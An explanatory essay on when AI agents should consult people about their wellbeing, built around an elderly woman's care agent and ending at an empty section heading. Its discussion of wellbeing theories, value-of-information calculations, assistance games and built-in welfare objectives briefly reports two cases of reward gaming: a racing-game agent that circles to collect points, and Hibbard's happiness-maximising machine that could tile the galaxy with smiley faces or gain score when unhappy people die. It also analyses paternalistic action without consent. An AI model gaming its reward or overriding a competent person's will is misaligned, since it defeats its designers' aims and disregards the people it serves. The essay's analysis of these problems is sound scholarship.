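# Must an AI agent decide case by case when to consult people about their wellbeing?

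## What does it mean for an AI agent to consult people about their wellbeing?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking a train, sending an email or rearranging a calendar. It repeatedly has to choose between acting on its own idea of what would be good for the person and consulting them. Consulting here means asking a person before acting, either to learn something or to get permission. Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. An agent may have to decide afresh each time whether to consult, or a concern for human welfare built into it could make asking unnecessary.

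The word "agent" has no settled meaning. According to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI emphasizes that agents finish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that they direct their own processes and use of tools. Such systems now act unprompted for many people. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. More than 10 million people activated Meta's agent, Muse, within about six weeks of its launch, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026).

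Suppose that one such agent helps Maria with her week. She is 78, lives alone and is able to manage her own affairs. The agent orders her shopping, keeps track of her appointments and reminds her to take her pills. It also uses a device on her kitchen table to estimate her mood from her face and voice, and the estimates have been falling for some weeks. A local service sends volunteers to visit older residents every day. The agent could book a visitor for Maria, consult her, or leave things as they are.

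Studies of older people give some idea of how Maria might feel about this. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews these studies and reports that many older adults preferred agents that wait for a request, and that those who liked proactive features, such as exercise reminders, still insisted on being able to switch them off. Maria may be an exception to these patterns.

### Objectives and proxy signals

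What the agent does with Maria's mood depends on its objective, the quantity that its makers built or trained it to increase. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) focuses on reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error which behaviour increases it. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the reward measures what the makers care about. One agent, rewarded for its score in the racing game CoastRunners, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

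The score was a proxy signal, something measurable that stands in for what people want. An agent needs a proxy for wellbeing more than for most goals, because no instrument measures wellbeing directly. The proxy might be a smile, a thumbs-up, or the tone in which Maria says good morning. Gabriel warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the state of the world that scores highest on it can be disastrous. How good a proxy Maria's face is depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers give three main answers.

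### Three theories of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the simplest version, measured pleasures and pains by how long they last and how intense they are. If he was right, Maria's face and voice are imperfect evidence of her wellbeing, and a visitor is good for her to the extent that her days feel better. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give someone, for life, the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without their knowing that none of it was happening. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as to feel that they are doing them. The objection is strong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against dismissing hedonism after a quick run-through of the objection.

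On desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Economists liked this view because choices reveal desires, while pleasure can't be observed directly. But satisfying a desire can leave someone no better off. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. A lifetime of satisfying that craving seems to add nothing to a person's wellbeing. In another case, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood chooses to stay one rather than become a cook or a gardener, with no idea what those lives are like. Some theorists therefore count only what a person would want with full information. That still leaves John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Maria may be a little like the monk, because if nobody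 has ever called on her regularly, she has little basis for refusing.

According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist. Company could well be on the list, in which case a visitor might do Maria good even on a day when she would rather be alone. But autonomy can be on it too, and then a visitor she did not choose also makes her worse off in one way.

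A falling mood reading bears directly on Maria's wellbeing for a hedonist, while a desire theorist would rather hear from Maria, and a list theorist would want to know much more about her life. None of these theories establishes that the agent may act, because a claim about what is good for Maria leaves open what others may do about it. Someone can consistently believe that company would benefit her whatever she thinks and that nobody should press it on her. Pressing it on her would be paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interference with a person against their will, on the ground that they will be better off for it.

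### Instructions, preferences and a person's good

Gabriel lists six things that an AI could align with, and in Maria's case each could call for a different action. Suppose she once told the agent never to let strangers into the flat. An agent that follows her *instructions* would book no visitors, not even a plumber when a pipe bursts. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An agent that follows her *expressed intentions* would do what she meant, which was perhaps only to keep salesmen out. Working out what she meant takes a good grasp of language and custom, and her intention may rest on a mistake.

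*Revealed preferences* are those a person's behaviour shows. Maria has turned down her neighbour's last few invitations, perhaps because she likes her own company, because the stairs hurt her knees, or because she cannot stand the neighbour. Many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and behaviour gives little guidance about situations that seldom arise, such as emergencies. Gabriel also points out that people prefer things that harm them, and that preferences adapt. Maria, for example, may have stopped wanting company because she stopped expecting it. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people whose lives have offered them little reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do.

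Maria's *informed preferences*, meaning what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, avoid errors of that sort. But the agent must then adjust the preferences it observes to guess what her informed preferences would be. Information also doesn't correct every bad aim, since a person can know all the facts and still want to hurt herself.

The fifth candidate is a person's *interest or well-being*, meaning what is objectively best for her, and this is what a built-in welfare objective aims at. Gabriel thinks it has much in its favour, because such an agent would not help people harm themselves and because disagreement about the core of wellbeing (health, security, shelter, relationships and so on) is fairly narrow. But I am not entitled to something just because it is in my interest, or I would be entitled to steal whatever benefits me. If the volunteer service has room for one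 more person and the man downstairs needs the place more than Maria does, the benefit to Maria does not settle who should have it.

The remaining option is *values*, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. Gabriel prefers it because moral principles can combine some direction from the person with limits that protect everyone's interests and rights. Someone has to choose those principles, and he proposes looking for a fair process by which people who reasonably disagree can choose them.

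When an agent consults Maria, her answer is an instruction and usually good evidence of what she intends. It is weaker evidence of what she would want with full information, and may be weaker still as evidence of what is best for her.

### Information and permission

An agent may want something from Maria other than evidence, though. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally 2026), a test of when AI agents stop to check with their users, separates asking for a missing fact from asking for approval. An agent that finds two files with the same name needs to know which one the user means, while an agent about to delete a file permanently may know everything relevant and still need approval. If the agent asks Maria "Do mornings suit you?", it is requesting a fact. "Shall I book someone?" is, or ought to be, a request for approval.

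People do not find the line easy to draw. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios in the test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.54 on whether the agent should hold back and 0.44 when they also had to say why. Pochampally had deliberately left a needed fact out of twelve scenarios, but a majority of the students chose "missing information" for only eight of them. With three annotators this is a rough indication, but it suggests that a person who is asked a question may be unsure which kind it is.

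Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe much the same difference through the role the user plays. A consultant supplies knowledge and preferences while the plan is still open, whereas an approver signs off on something the agent has already decided. In their example of an agent writing a report, the agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, but asks an approver only to accept or reject its plan for a bulleted document.

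An agent's access can also be confused with a request from the user. Maria has connected the agent to her calendar and to the volunteer service, so it can book a visitor, but she never asked for one. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, uses two hospital patients to examine why a person's permission should matter when the facts are already known. Each needs a feeding tube and refuses it. Carl is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and is not competent to decide. The person who decides for him may still go along with his refusal, because forcing surgery on him could do more harm than good, and perhaps because having his way is itself part of his good. Carl's refusal is then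 one consideration among others, and in this case it outweighs them. Groll calls this *substantially decisive*. Bob, the other patient, understands the risks and benefits. His doctor may think he is wrong and try to change his mind, but she may not weigh his refusal against the benefits of the operation, because the decision belongs to him. Groll calls Bob's will *structurally decisive*.

Both patients go without the tube, so the outcome does not show the difference. Groll concludes that we can disrespect someone even while doing what he wants because he wants it, by treating a Bob as though he were a Carl. An agent might ask Maria about the visitor, add her "no" to the mood readings in its estimate of her welfare, and book nobody because the "no" is just enough to decide against a visit. Had the readings been slightly worse, it would have booked the visitor anyway. The agent has used her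 refusal as information, and on Groll's account, because Maria is competent, it has wronged her even though she got her way.

An agent would not avoid paternalism by keeping quiet. In another of Groll's cases, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never considered whether he would want that. She doesn't go against his wishes, but Groll still considers her act paternalistic.

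### Three policies

An agent could follow one of three policies about when to ask.

The agent could always ask, at least before doing anything that affects Maria's wellbeing. Feng and colleagues point out that even a very capable agent can work this way, because how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from how much it is able to do. But as Pochampally remarks, asking about everything defeats the purpose of having an agent. Feng and colleagues also worry about users who approve whatever comes up. If Maria has to confirm every tin of soup, she may well say yes to the visitor without listening.

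The agent could judge each case, asking when a question seems worth the trouble and otherwise acting. Decision theory has a formula for what a question is worth. Under this policy, the agent would go ahead with the soup without asking and would probably ask about the visitor. The policy depends on the agent's judgement. Feng and colleagues ask developers when an agent should consult people and how it can reliably recognise a consequential action, but leave both questions open.

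Alternatively, the agent could never ask, because its objective refers directly to human wellbeing and it pursues that without being told to. In the pure form of this policy, an agent that expects a visitor to do Maria good books one without telling her. People who want AI to promote welfare need not go so far. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for systems that actively support human flourishing, but it wants users to author the goals, and it distinguishes guidance people have consented to from goals others impose on them. Maria might tell the agent once that she would like help seeing more people, and leave the rest to it. The agent would still have consulted her, but only at the start.

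The agents now on sale combine fixed rules with case-by-case decisions. Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, and Dots follow permissions and rules that the user can customise. A free visit from a volunteer is neither an email nor a purchase, so a person or a system would have to decide whether it counts as sensitive.

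## How can an agent work out whether to ask in a particular case?

An agent that judges each case separately needs a way to compare its options. Decision theorists use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The agent can include asking a question in this comparison, because the answer may change what it does next. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts.

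The idea is older than AI agents. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Robert Schlaifer measured it in 1959 as the money someone could expect to gain by learning an uncertain fact before choosing. In 1961, he and Howard Raiffa measured it as a gain in expected utility, a score for how good an outcome is for the person choosing. Utility can also account for dislike of risk and for outcomes without a price, such as companionship.

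### What one question is worth

Suppose the agent thinks a visitor has a 70% chance of doing Maria good and a 30% chance of doing her harm, because strangers in the flat may make her anxious. The good counts as +10, the harm as −20 and no visit as 0. Asking a question subtracts 1, for the trouble of listening and replying.

Booking without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so an agent that couldn't ask would book, though only just.

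To work out the value of asking, the agent considers each answer it might get. Suppose for now that Maria knows whether a visitor would be good for her and says so truthfully. With probability 0.7 she welcomes the idea, and the agent books a visit worth 10. With probability 0.3 she doesn't, and the agent does nothing, which is worth 0. The average is 7, and subtracting 1 for the question itself leaves 6. Asking is better than booking without asking only because, in 30% of cases, her answer stops a harmful visit.

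Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that a visitor would do her good. Booking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9. Asking would occasionally prevent harm, but too rarely to justify the point it takes away. Asking is better than booking once the chance of harm exceeds 5%, because it loses 1 point every time but saves 20 whenever the visit would have been harmful. If harm is more than 90% likely, the agent does best to neither ask nor book.

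| Chance that a visitor does Maria good | Book | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0 |

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the calculation a general form for agents built on language models. The agent holds a belief *b*, a list of the things the user might want with a probability for each. *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action under that belief. For each possible answer *y* to a question, the agent estimates how likely that answer is and what its belief would become. The net value of the question, at cost *c*, is then

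Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*) − *c*.

The agent asks whichever question scores highest, updates its belief, and repeats until no question scores above zero.

A simpler rule is to ask whenever confidence falls below some fixed level, but this ignores the stakes. Suppose Maria knows she has a weakened immune system but the agent doesn't, and an infection from a visitor would count as −200. Even at 99% confidence, booking is now worth only 7.9, while asking is still worth 8.9. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches by mixing a game of guessing an animal, where a correct guess earned 1 point, with diagnosing a disease from a doctor-patient conversation, where a correct diagnosis earned 10. Across this and two shopping and travel tasks, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

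The calculation still works if Maria's answer isn't always right. If she were right 90% of the time, asking would be worth 4.7 in the original example. Asking is no longer better than booking when she is right less than about 62% of the time, because an answer not much better than a coin toss doesn't justify the burden of asking.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no value as information if no answer could change the agent's belief, its authorisation, or the value of anything it might do next. The table leaves out authorisation, so the agent books without asking at 99%. If a visit needs Maria's consent, booking without it should not be an option, and the agent has to ask however sure it is. The calculation won't produce that requirement, so a designer has to add it.

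### The cost of interrupting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied this reasoning to software that offers help unasked. He described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned a user's email as they opened it and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. The program learned to make the estimate from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

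Horvitz gave a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. Asking someone who doesn't want the service usually annoys them less than carrying it out would, but asking someone who does want it is usually a little worse than just doing it. The expected utilities of inaction, asking and acting form three straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and their crossings give two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the program does nothing, between the two it asks, and above the upper one it acts. In Maria's case the thresholds are a 10% and a 95% chance that a visitor would do her good.

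The thresholds shift with circumstances. If Maria is on the phone to her sister and an interruption would subtract 4 points instead of 1, the range in which the agent should ask her narrows to between 40% and 80%. The agent could also wait until she hangs up. Horvitz measured how long users spent on a message before they wanted the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a while. Users could also set the thresholds themselves, so people who hated interruptions only had to say so once.

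### Assistance games

LookOut had to guess only one narrow goal, but Maria's agent is uncertain about much more, including what she values and how much. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled this wider problem as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible set of preferences.

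The robot's objective is always to increase the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If it instead copied the preferences people display, a robot that watched someone get coffee in the morning would start trying to get coffee for itself. Since both the person and the robot gain when the robot knows more, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming it to ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint strategy can depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward, not on the rest of the history. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the person therefore has to consider the robot's belief too, because the robot acts on it.

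Suppose a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as her best effort and had no other evidence would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, and a robot that interprets the signal correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. People have reason to behave differently around a machine that is learning from them, so an agent that treats everything they do as direct evidence of their preferences can misjudge them.

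In an assistance game, the robot can ask a question as one of its moves, giving something up to learn more about what the person wants. The basic game has only one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a robot that serves several people with different preferences. When the robot adds up everyone's benefit, each person may gain by misleading it. If Maria and the man downstairs both want the last place with the volunteer service, and the same agent is helping both of them, each has some reason to sound lonelier than they are. The paper examines how much this temptation shrinks when people have to show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up.

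### REVOIR

When the moves in an assistance game are sentences in ordinary language, nobody can solve the game exactly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximation called REVOIR, which uses a language model to estimate every quantity in the calculation and runs through a loop at each turn.

Suppose Maria tells her agent, "I'd like a bit more going on this week." REVOIR would first have the model list several things she might mean, such as regular visitors, a trip out, or more calls with her sister. In one of the tests, the list had five entries. The model scores each entry from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the program converts the scores into probabilities, which make up the agent's belief about what Maria means.

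Next the model drafts some questions, such as "Would you rather go out or have people round?" For each question, the model plays Maria once for each entry on the list and writes the reply she would give if she meant that entry. After each imagined reply, the program updates the belief, drafts an action to suit the updated belief, and has the model score that action. The average of the scores is the value of the question.

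REVOIR then subtracts the effort of reading the question and writing a reply, and compares the result with the value of acting at once. The agent asks when asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, acting also has some information value, because the agent learns from the correction. Whether Maria's agent should ask her about a visitor therefore depends partly on how easily she can cancel the visit.

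Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen, where an agent carried out tasks such as making an omelette for a user with hidden preferences, for example for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of these preferences for users whose profiles appeared among its examples and 56% for users it had no examples of. A model trained specifically to ask useful questions in this kitchen satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

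| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples of other users | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

Surprisingly, REVOIR beat always asking by about 6 points, but without the examples the two scored about the same. The lead therefore probably comes more from knowing what people's preferences tend to look like than from choosing better questions. The saving in questions is more robust, because two questions did about as well as 22 even without examples.

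The second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. With one small model, REVOIR asked about two questions per conversation when its answer was final, and only one when the user could correct it. None of the other methods cut back in this way. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, an ordinary reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it replies, it asked for fewer clarifications, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. They suggest that the extra reasoning went into refining an answer rather than checking whether the model had understood the question. If so, more capable reasoning won't by itself produce an agent that can tell when to consult people.

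Language models played the users in both tests. Nine people checked a sample of conversations from the factual test, which covered film trivia, and their verdict on whether the user would have been satisfied matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. That is decent agreement, but it is little evidence of whether a model could play Maria.

### Attention is limited

The example's figure of 1 for the burden of asking Maria is an assumption. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the burden that questions place on people. They counted one unit of attention for each question, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to another if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. When people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched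 this measure 75% of the time, leaving out ties.

They then ran eight language models on customer-service tasks. Limiting the agents to one to three questions cut the demand on attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task score. A filter adapted from the method of Dong and colleagues, which allowed a question only if its estimated value was high enough, left the demand on attention about the same, at 30.7 on a 100-point scale against 29.5 with no filter.

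The filter estimated how much an answer would tell the agent about the user's needs, rather than how much it would improve the outcome, so its poor result is only indirect evidence against the value of information. An agent could learn a lot about Maria by asking about her childhood without learning anything that helps it decide whether to book a visitor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR with the same kind of substitution, and on the factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini it asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as the original for similar accuracy. Still, if people who know the theory estimate the wrong quantity, the method is harder to apply than the formula suggests.

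*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents and is available only some of the time. Each agent is missing one piece of information, and can search the records for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with nothing else to do should often search first, but if it has other work, asking at once can be better, since the answer may arrive while it is busy. In one example, giving an agent one extra unit of work raised the chance that the person had to answer a question from 50% to 75%. The agent behaved optimally both times, so counting questions is a poor way to judge an agent.

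Wang and colleagues also show that an agent cannot work out the priority of its question from its own case alone. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, and task B is less urgent but its answer probably isn't. If only those two are waiting, the person should answer A first. Adding a third task, C, that only the person can resolve puts B first, because the agent on task A will probably find its answer while the person deals with B, leaving the person free for C. If separate agents handle Maria's shopping, appointments and visits, the right time to ask her about the visitor depends on what the other agents need from her.

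Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its total penalty for delay and interruption was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. But the agents in the model never act on a guess, and every answer they get is correct. The model leaves out the harm from a mistaken action, which is the main thing at stake with the visitor.

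### Timing within a task

An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents tasks with part of the instructions missing, then supplied that part after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps, in more than 6,000 runs.

On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time, where success means at least one good result in three tries. Agents that learned the goal after 10% of the steps succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents that had it from the start. Success fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the steps, and by 70% learning it no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent, and supplying them still helped a little halfway through. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the earlier work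 depends on the missing information, since an agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly everything it does.

The pattern is weaker on other tasks. On a set of office tasks, the point at which agents learned a missing goal made no reliable difference, perhaps because they mostly failed anyway. On code repairs, learning the goal after 90% of the steps still raised success from 46% to 71%. So the advice to settle goals early is sound, but the sharp cut-off at 10% comes from one group of short tasks. On their own, the tested models, which are now about a year old, asked around halfway through or not at all.

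For Maria, this favours asking about the visitor before the agent contacts the service and agrees a time. After that, saying no would mean cancelling on a volunteer, and she may say yes to avoid the fuss.

### The estimate behind the calculation

Every number in the visitor example came from the agent's own estimate of what is good for Maria, so the calculation is only as sound as that estimate. Suppose the true chance of a good result is still 70%, but the agent has read too much into her falling mood and puts it at 99%. It books the visit without asking and expects a value of 9.7. On average the visit is worth 1, and asking first would have been worth 6. The agent can't detect this mistake from the formula, because its overconfidence also makes asking look pointless.

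REVOIR shows that the way an agent represents its beliefs about a user can greatly affect how well it meets their preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two representations in a kitchen setting. One weighed up complete sets of preferences, and the other tracked the probability of each preference separately. The rule for asking was the same, and the agents asked roughly two questions with either representation. With no examples to learn from, the agent that tracked preferences separately satisfied 49.5% of preferences for unfamiliar users, compared with 33.0% for the agent that weighed up complete sets.

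Scoring the outcomes is also difficult. REVOIR has no access to the user's true reward, so a language model estimates how well each action would serve each possible intent. In the kitchen, these estimates can be checked against a list of preferences that the experimenters wrote, but nobody has such a list for Maria. The +10 and −20 might come from her mood readings, what she has said in the past, or a theory of wellbeing. The monk and the grass-counter suggest that each of these can be wrong about her.

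A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *Value of Information: Four Examples* explains that such calculations assume what decision analysts call a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. The contributor thinks choosing a career fits this assumption badly, because listing the options is probably harder than picking one. Maria's life doesn't fit it well either. The agent can value a question only by the difference the answer would make among the possibilities on its list. The readings might be falling because the bulb over her kitchen table has gone out and her face hardly shows on camera. If the agent's list contains only loneliness, illness and a wish for quiet, it has no reason to ask about the light.

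## What would a built-in concern for human welfare look like?

The formula for when to ask assumes that the agent's objective already includes how well Maria's life goes. An ordinary AI system may not have such an objective. Several researchers have proposed designs that would build it in, so that the agent would pursue human welfare even without being told to. The designs differ in what the agent pursues and how it measures that, and therefore in how much the agent would still need to ask people.

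### Machines that want people to be happy

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building in a concern for human welfare in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He considered Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being and require it to obey any order that doesn't conflict with this. Hibbard thought that laws could not control a machine much more intelligent than its makers. Every law is ambiguous and needs interpretation, and he worried that such a machine might search its own laws for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer.

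He wanted to give the machine an emotion instead, by which he meant a value that rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour as the machine learns. Engineers would first train a fairly simple system to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser permanently into a far more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were not. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and its predictions would count as rewards too. Health and wealth could serve as further measures.

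In Maria's flat, the agent would then try to raise the readings from the device on the kitchen table as well as learn from them, and nobody would have to tell it that she mattered.

A year later, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard explained why he did not want people to rule on the machine's behaviour case by case. He argued that laws protect nobody if the machine interprets them itself, and that people who tried to interpret them would be "swamped" by the complexity of the problems that a much more intelligent machine faces. But he trusted people's judgement about themselves, and compared his design to democracy, which treats people as the best judges of their own interests. Their happiness or unhappiness would serve as their judgement of the results, and they would not need to understand how the machine had produced them.

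The most attractive part of the proposal is that it asks people to judge results. Maria could not evaluate a plan that assigns volunteers to 10,000 residents, but she knows whether her own week was good. The argument is weaker for a plan to send her one visitor, because she can judge that plan beforehand, and judging the result afterward would be too late to prevent a visit she didn't want.

Hibbard spent much of his later work on which happiness the machine should count. Suppose three residents score 8, 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy one dies. Hibbard recognized this problem in 2001 and suggested as a model a mother who values each child and attends most to the one in need. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he added that the machine could go on counting people after their deaths at the lowest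 possible value. The resident's death would then lower the average to 5.3.

He also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to the distant future. Suppose encouraging Maria to skip her physiotherapy would make her 5 points happier today and 1 point less happy in each of the next ten weeks. If each week counts half as much as the week before, the later losses add up to only about 1, and the machine encourages her to skip it. If each week counts 99% as much, they add up to about 9.5, and it doesn't.

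In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) settled on long-term life satisfaction, as expressed by each person, and on helping the least happy first. He conceded that the machine might spend all its effort on a person whom nothing could console, and he left such questions to democratic politics.

The 2004 paper also replaced the permanent recogniser with one that keeps learning, because the machines themselves would change the world. One process would learn to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. A separate process would learn how to act, with the happiness that the recogniser detected as its reward. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine of the 2001 kind might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied on a mailing list that, among other things, Yudkowsky had ignored this newer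 design.

People's agreement about whether someone is happy is a form of consultation, but it doesn't cover whether the machine may act. Anyone who can sway that agreement can also change what counts as happiness. Hibbard's machine would ask Maria about the visitor if asking tended to make her happier, just as it would do anything else that made her happier. Her "no" would matter because ignoring it would upset her, which in Groll's terms makes her will substantially decisive at most.

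Hibbard came closer to giving people's wishes a separate role when he discussed machines that keep people company. He thought a machine that wanted to be with people could be dangerous, because some people, like Greta Garbo, want to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people *want* to be with it, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them. A designer could extend this rule to volunteers, so that the agent would gain nothing from a visitor Maria didn't want.

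### Caring and knowing

Hibbard was writing about machines that did not exist. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained very simple agents to find out what it takes for one to help another. They started from homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its internal state within the range it needs to survive. Each agent has a *drive*, a number that grows as its energy moves away from a healthy level, and the agent is rewarded by how much that number falls from one moment to the next.

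Their first task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes the food, which restores the Partner's. A run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row.

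The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A Possessor that looks after only itself should always eat, because passing leaves it with a 10% risk of running low. Yoshida and Man gave some Possessors a different drive, which they call homeostatic coupling:

*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

When the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy, the Possessor does better by passing the food. If it eats, its coupled drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. If it passes, its drive at the next step is about 0.37 on average, even allowing for the risk to itself. When both have low energy, its drive is still 1.55 if it eats but about 3.02 if it passes. With a weight of 0.5, the Possessor therefore feeds itself first and the Partner afterwards.

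Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, which differed in whether they could observe the Partner's energy and whether it entered their drive.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's energy counts in its drive | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
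| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food mostly when the Partner needs it |

The Possessor that could see the Partner starving, but had no stake in it, did no better than the one that could see nothing. Yoshida and Man's analysis of the game had predicted this, since eating was always the best action for an uncoupled agent. The experiment confirms, in a simple case, that information about someone's need doesn't change an agent's behavior unless its objective gives it a reason to use that information.

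In the affective condition, the Possessor was concerned for the Partner but had no information about its needs. It kept both agents alive by oversupplying the Partner, which worked because extra food did no harm in this game. A similar agent for Maria would badly want her to have company but couldn't tell when she was lonely, so it would book a visitor every day. She might find this worse than having no agent. An agent in the cognitive condition would track her mood precisely but wouldn't act on it, and would go on ordering soup.

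Consulting people helps an agent learn about their welfare. An agent that doesn't care about Maria's welfare has no use for her answer, so teaching it to ask questions would not make it care about her. A built-in objective would supply that concern, but not the information the agent would get by asking.

In two further tasks the agents could move. In one, an agent could become immobilised, and a coupled partner learned to fetch food and bring it back. Yoshida and Man then took away the Possessor's direct view of the Partner's energy and gave each agent an outward expression, like a face, made up of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to the Partner's. In a version of the food task with movement, runs with full empathy lasted over 2,600 steps on average, compared with about 350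 for Possessors that decoded the Partner's state but had no stake in it.

Yoshida and Man were surprised that an affective Possessor with an untrained decoder, whose reading of the Partner was essentially arbitrary, still kept the pair alive for about 1,600 steps on average. They leave the explanation to further experiments, and the results varied widely between runs. But the finding suggests that a Partner living longer doesn't prove the agent understood it.

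The decoding also works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way, but Maria's agent has no face and no energy of its own to learn from. Everyone in these tasks needs the same thing, which the experimenters specified in advance, so the agents never have to work out what is good for the Partner.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

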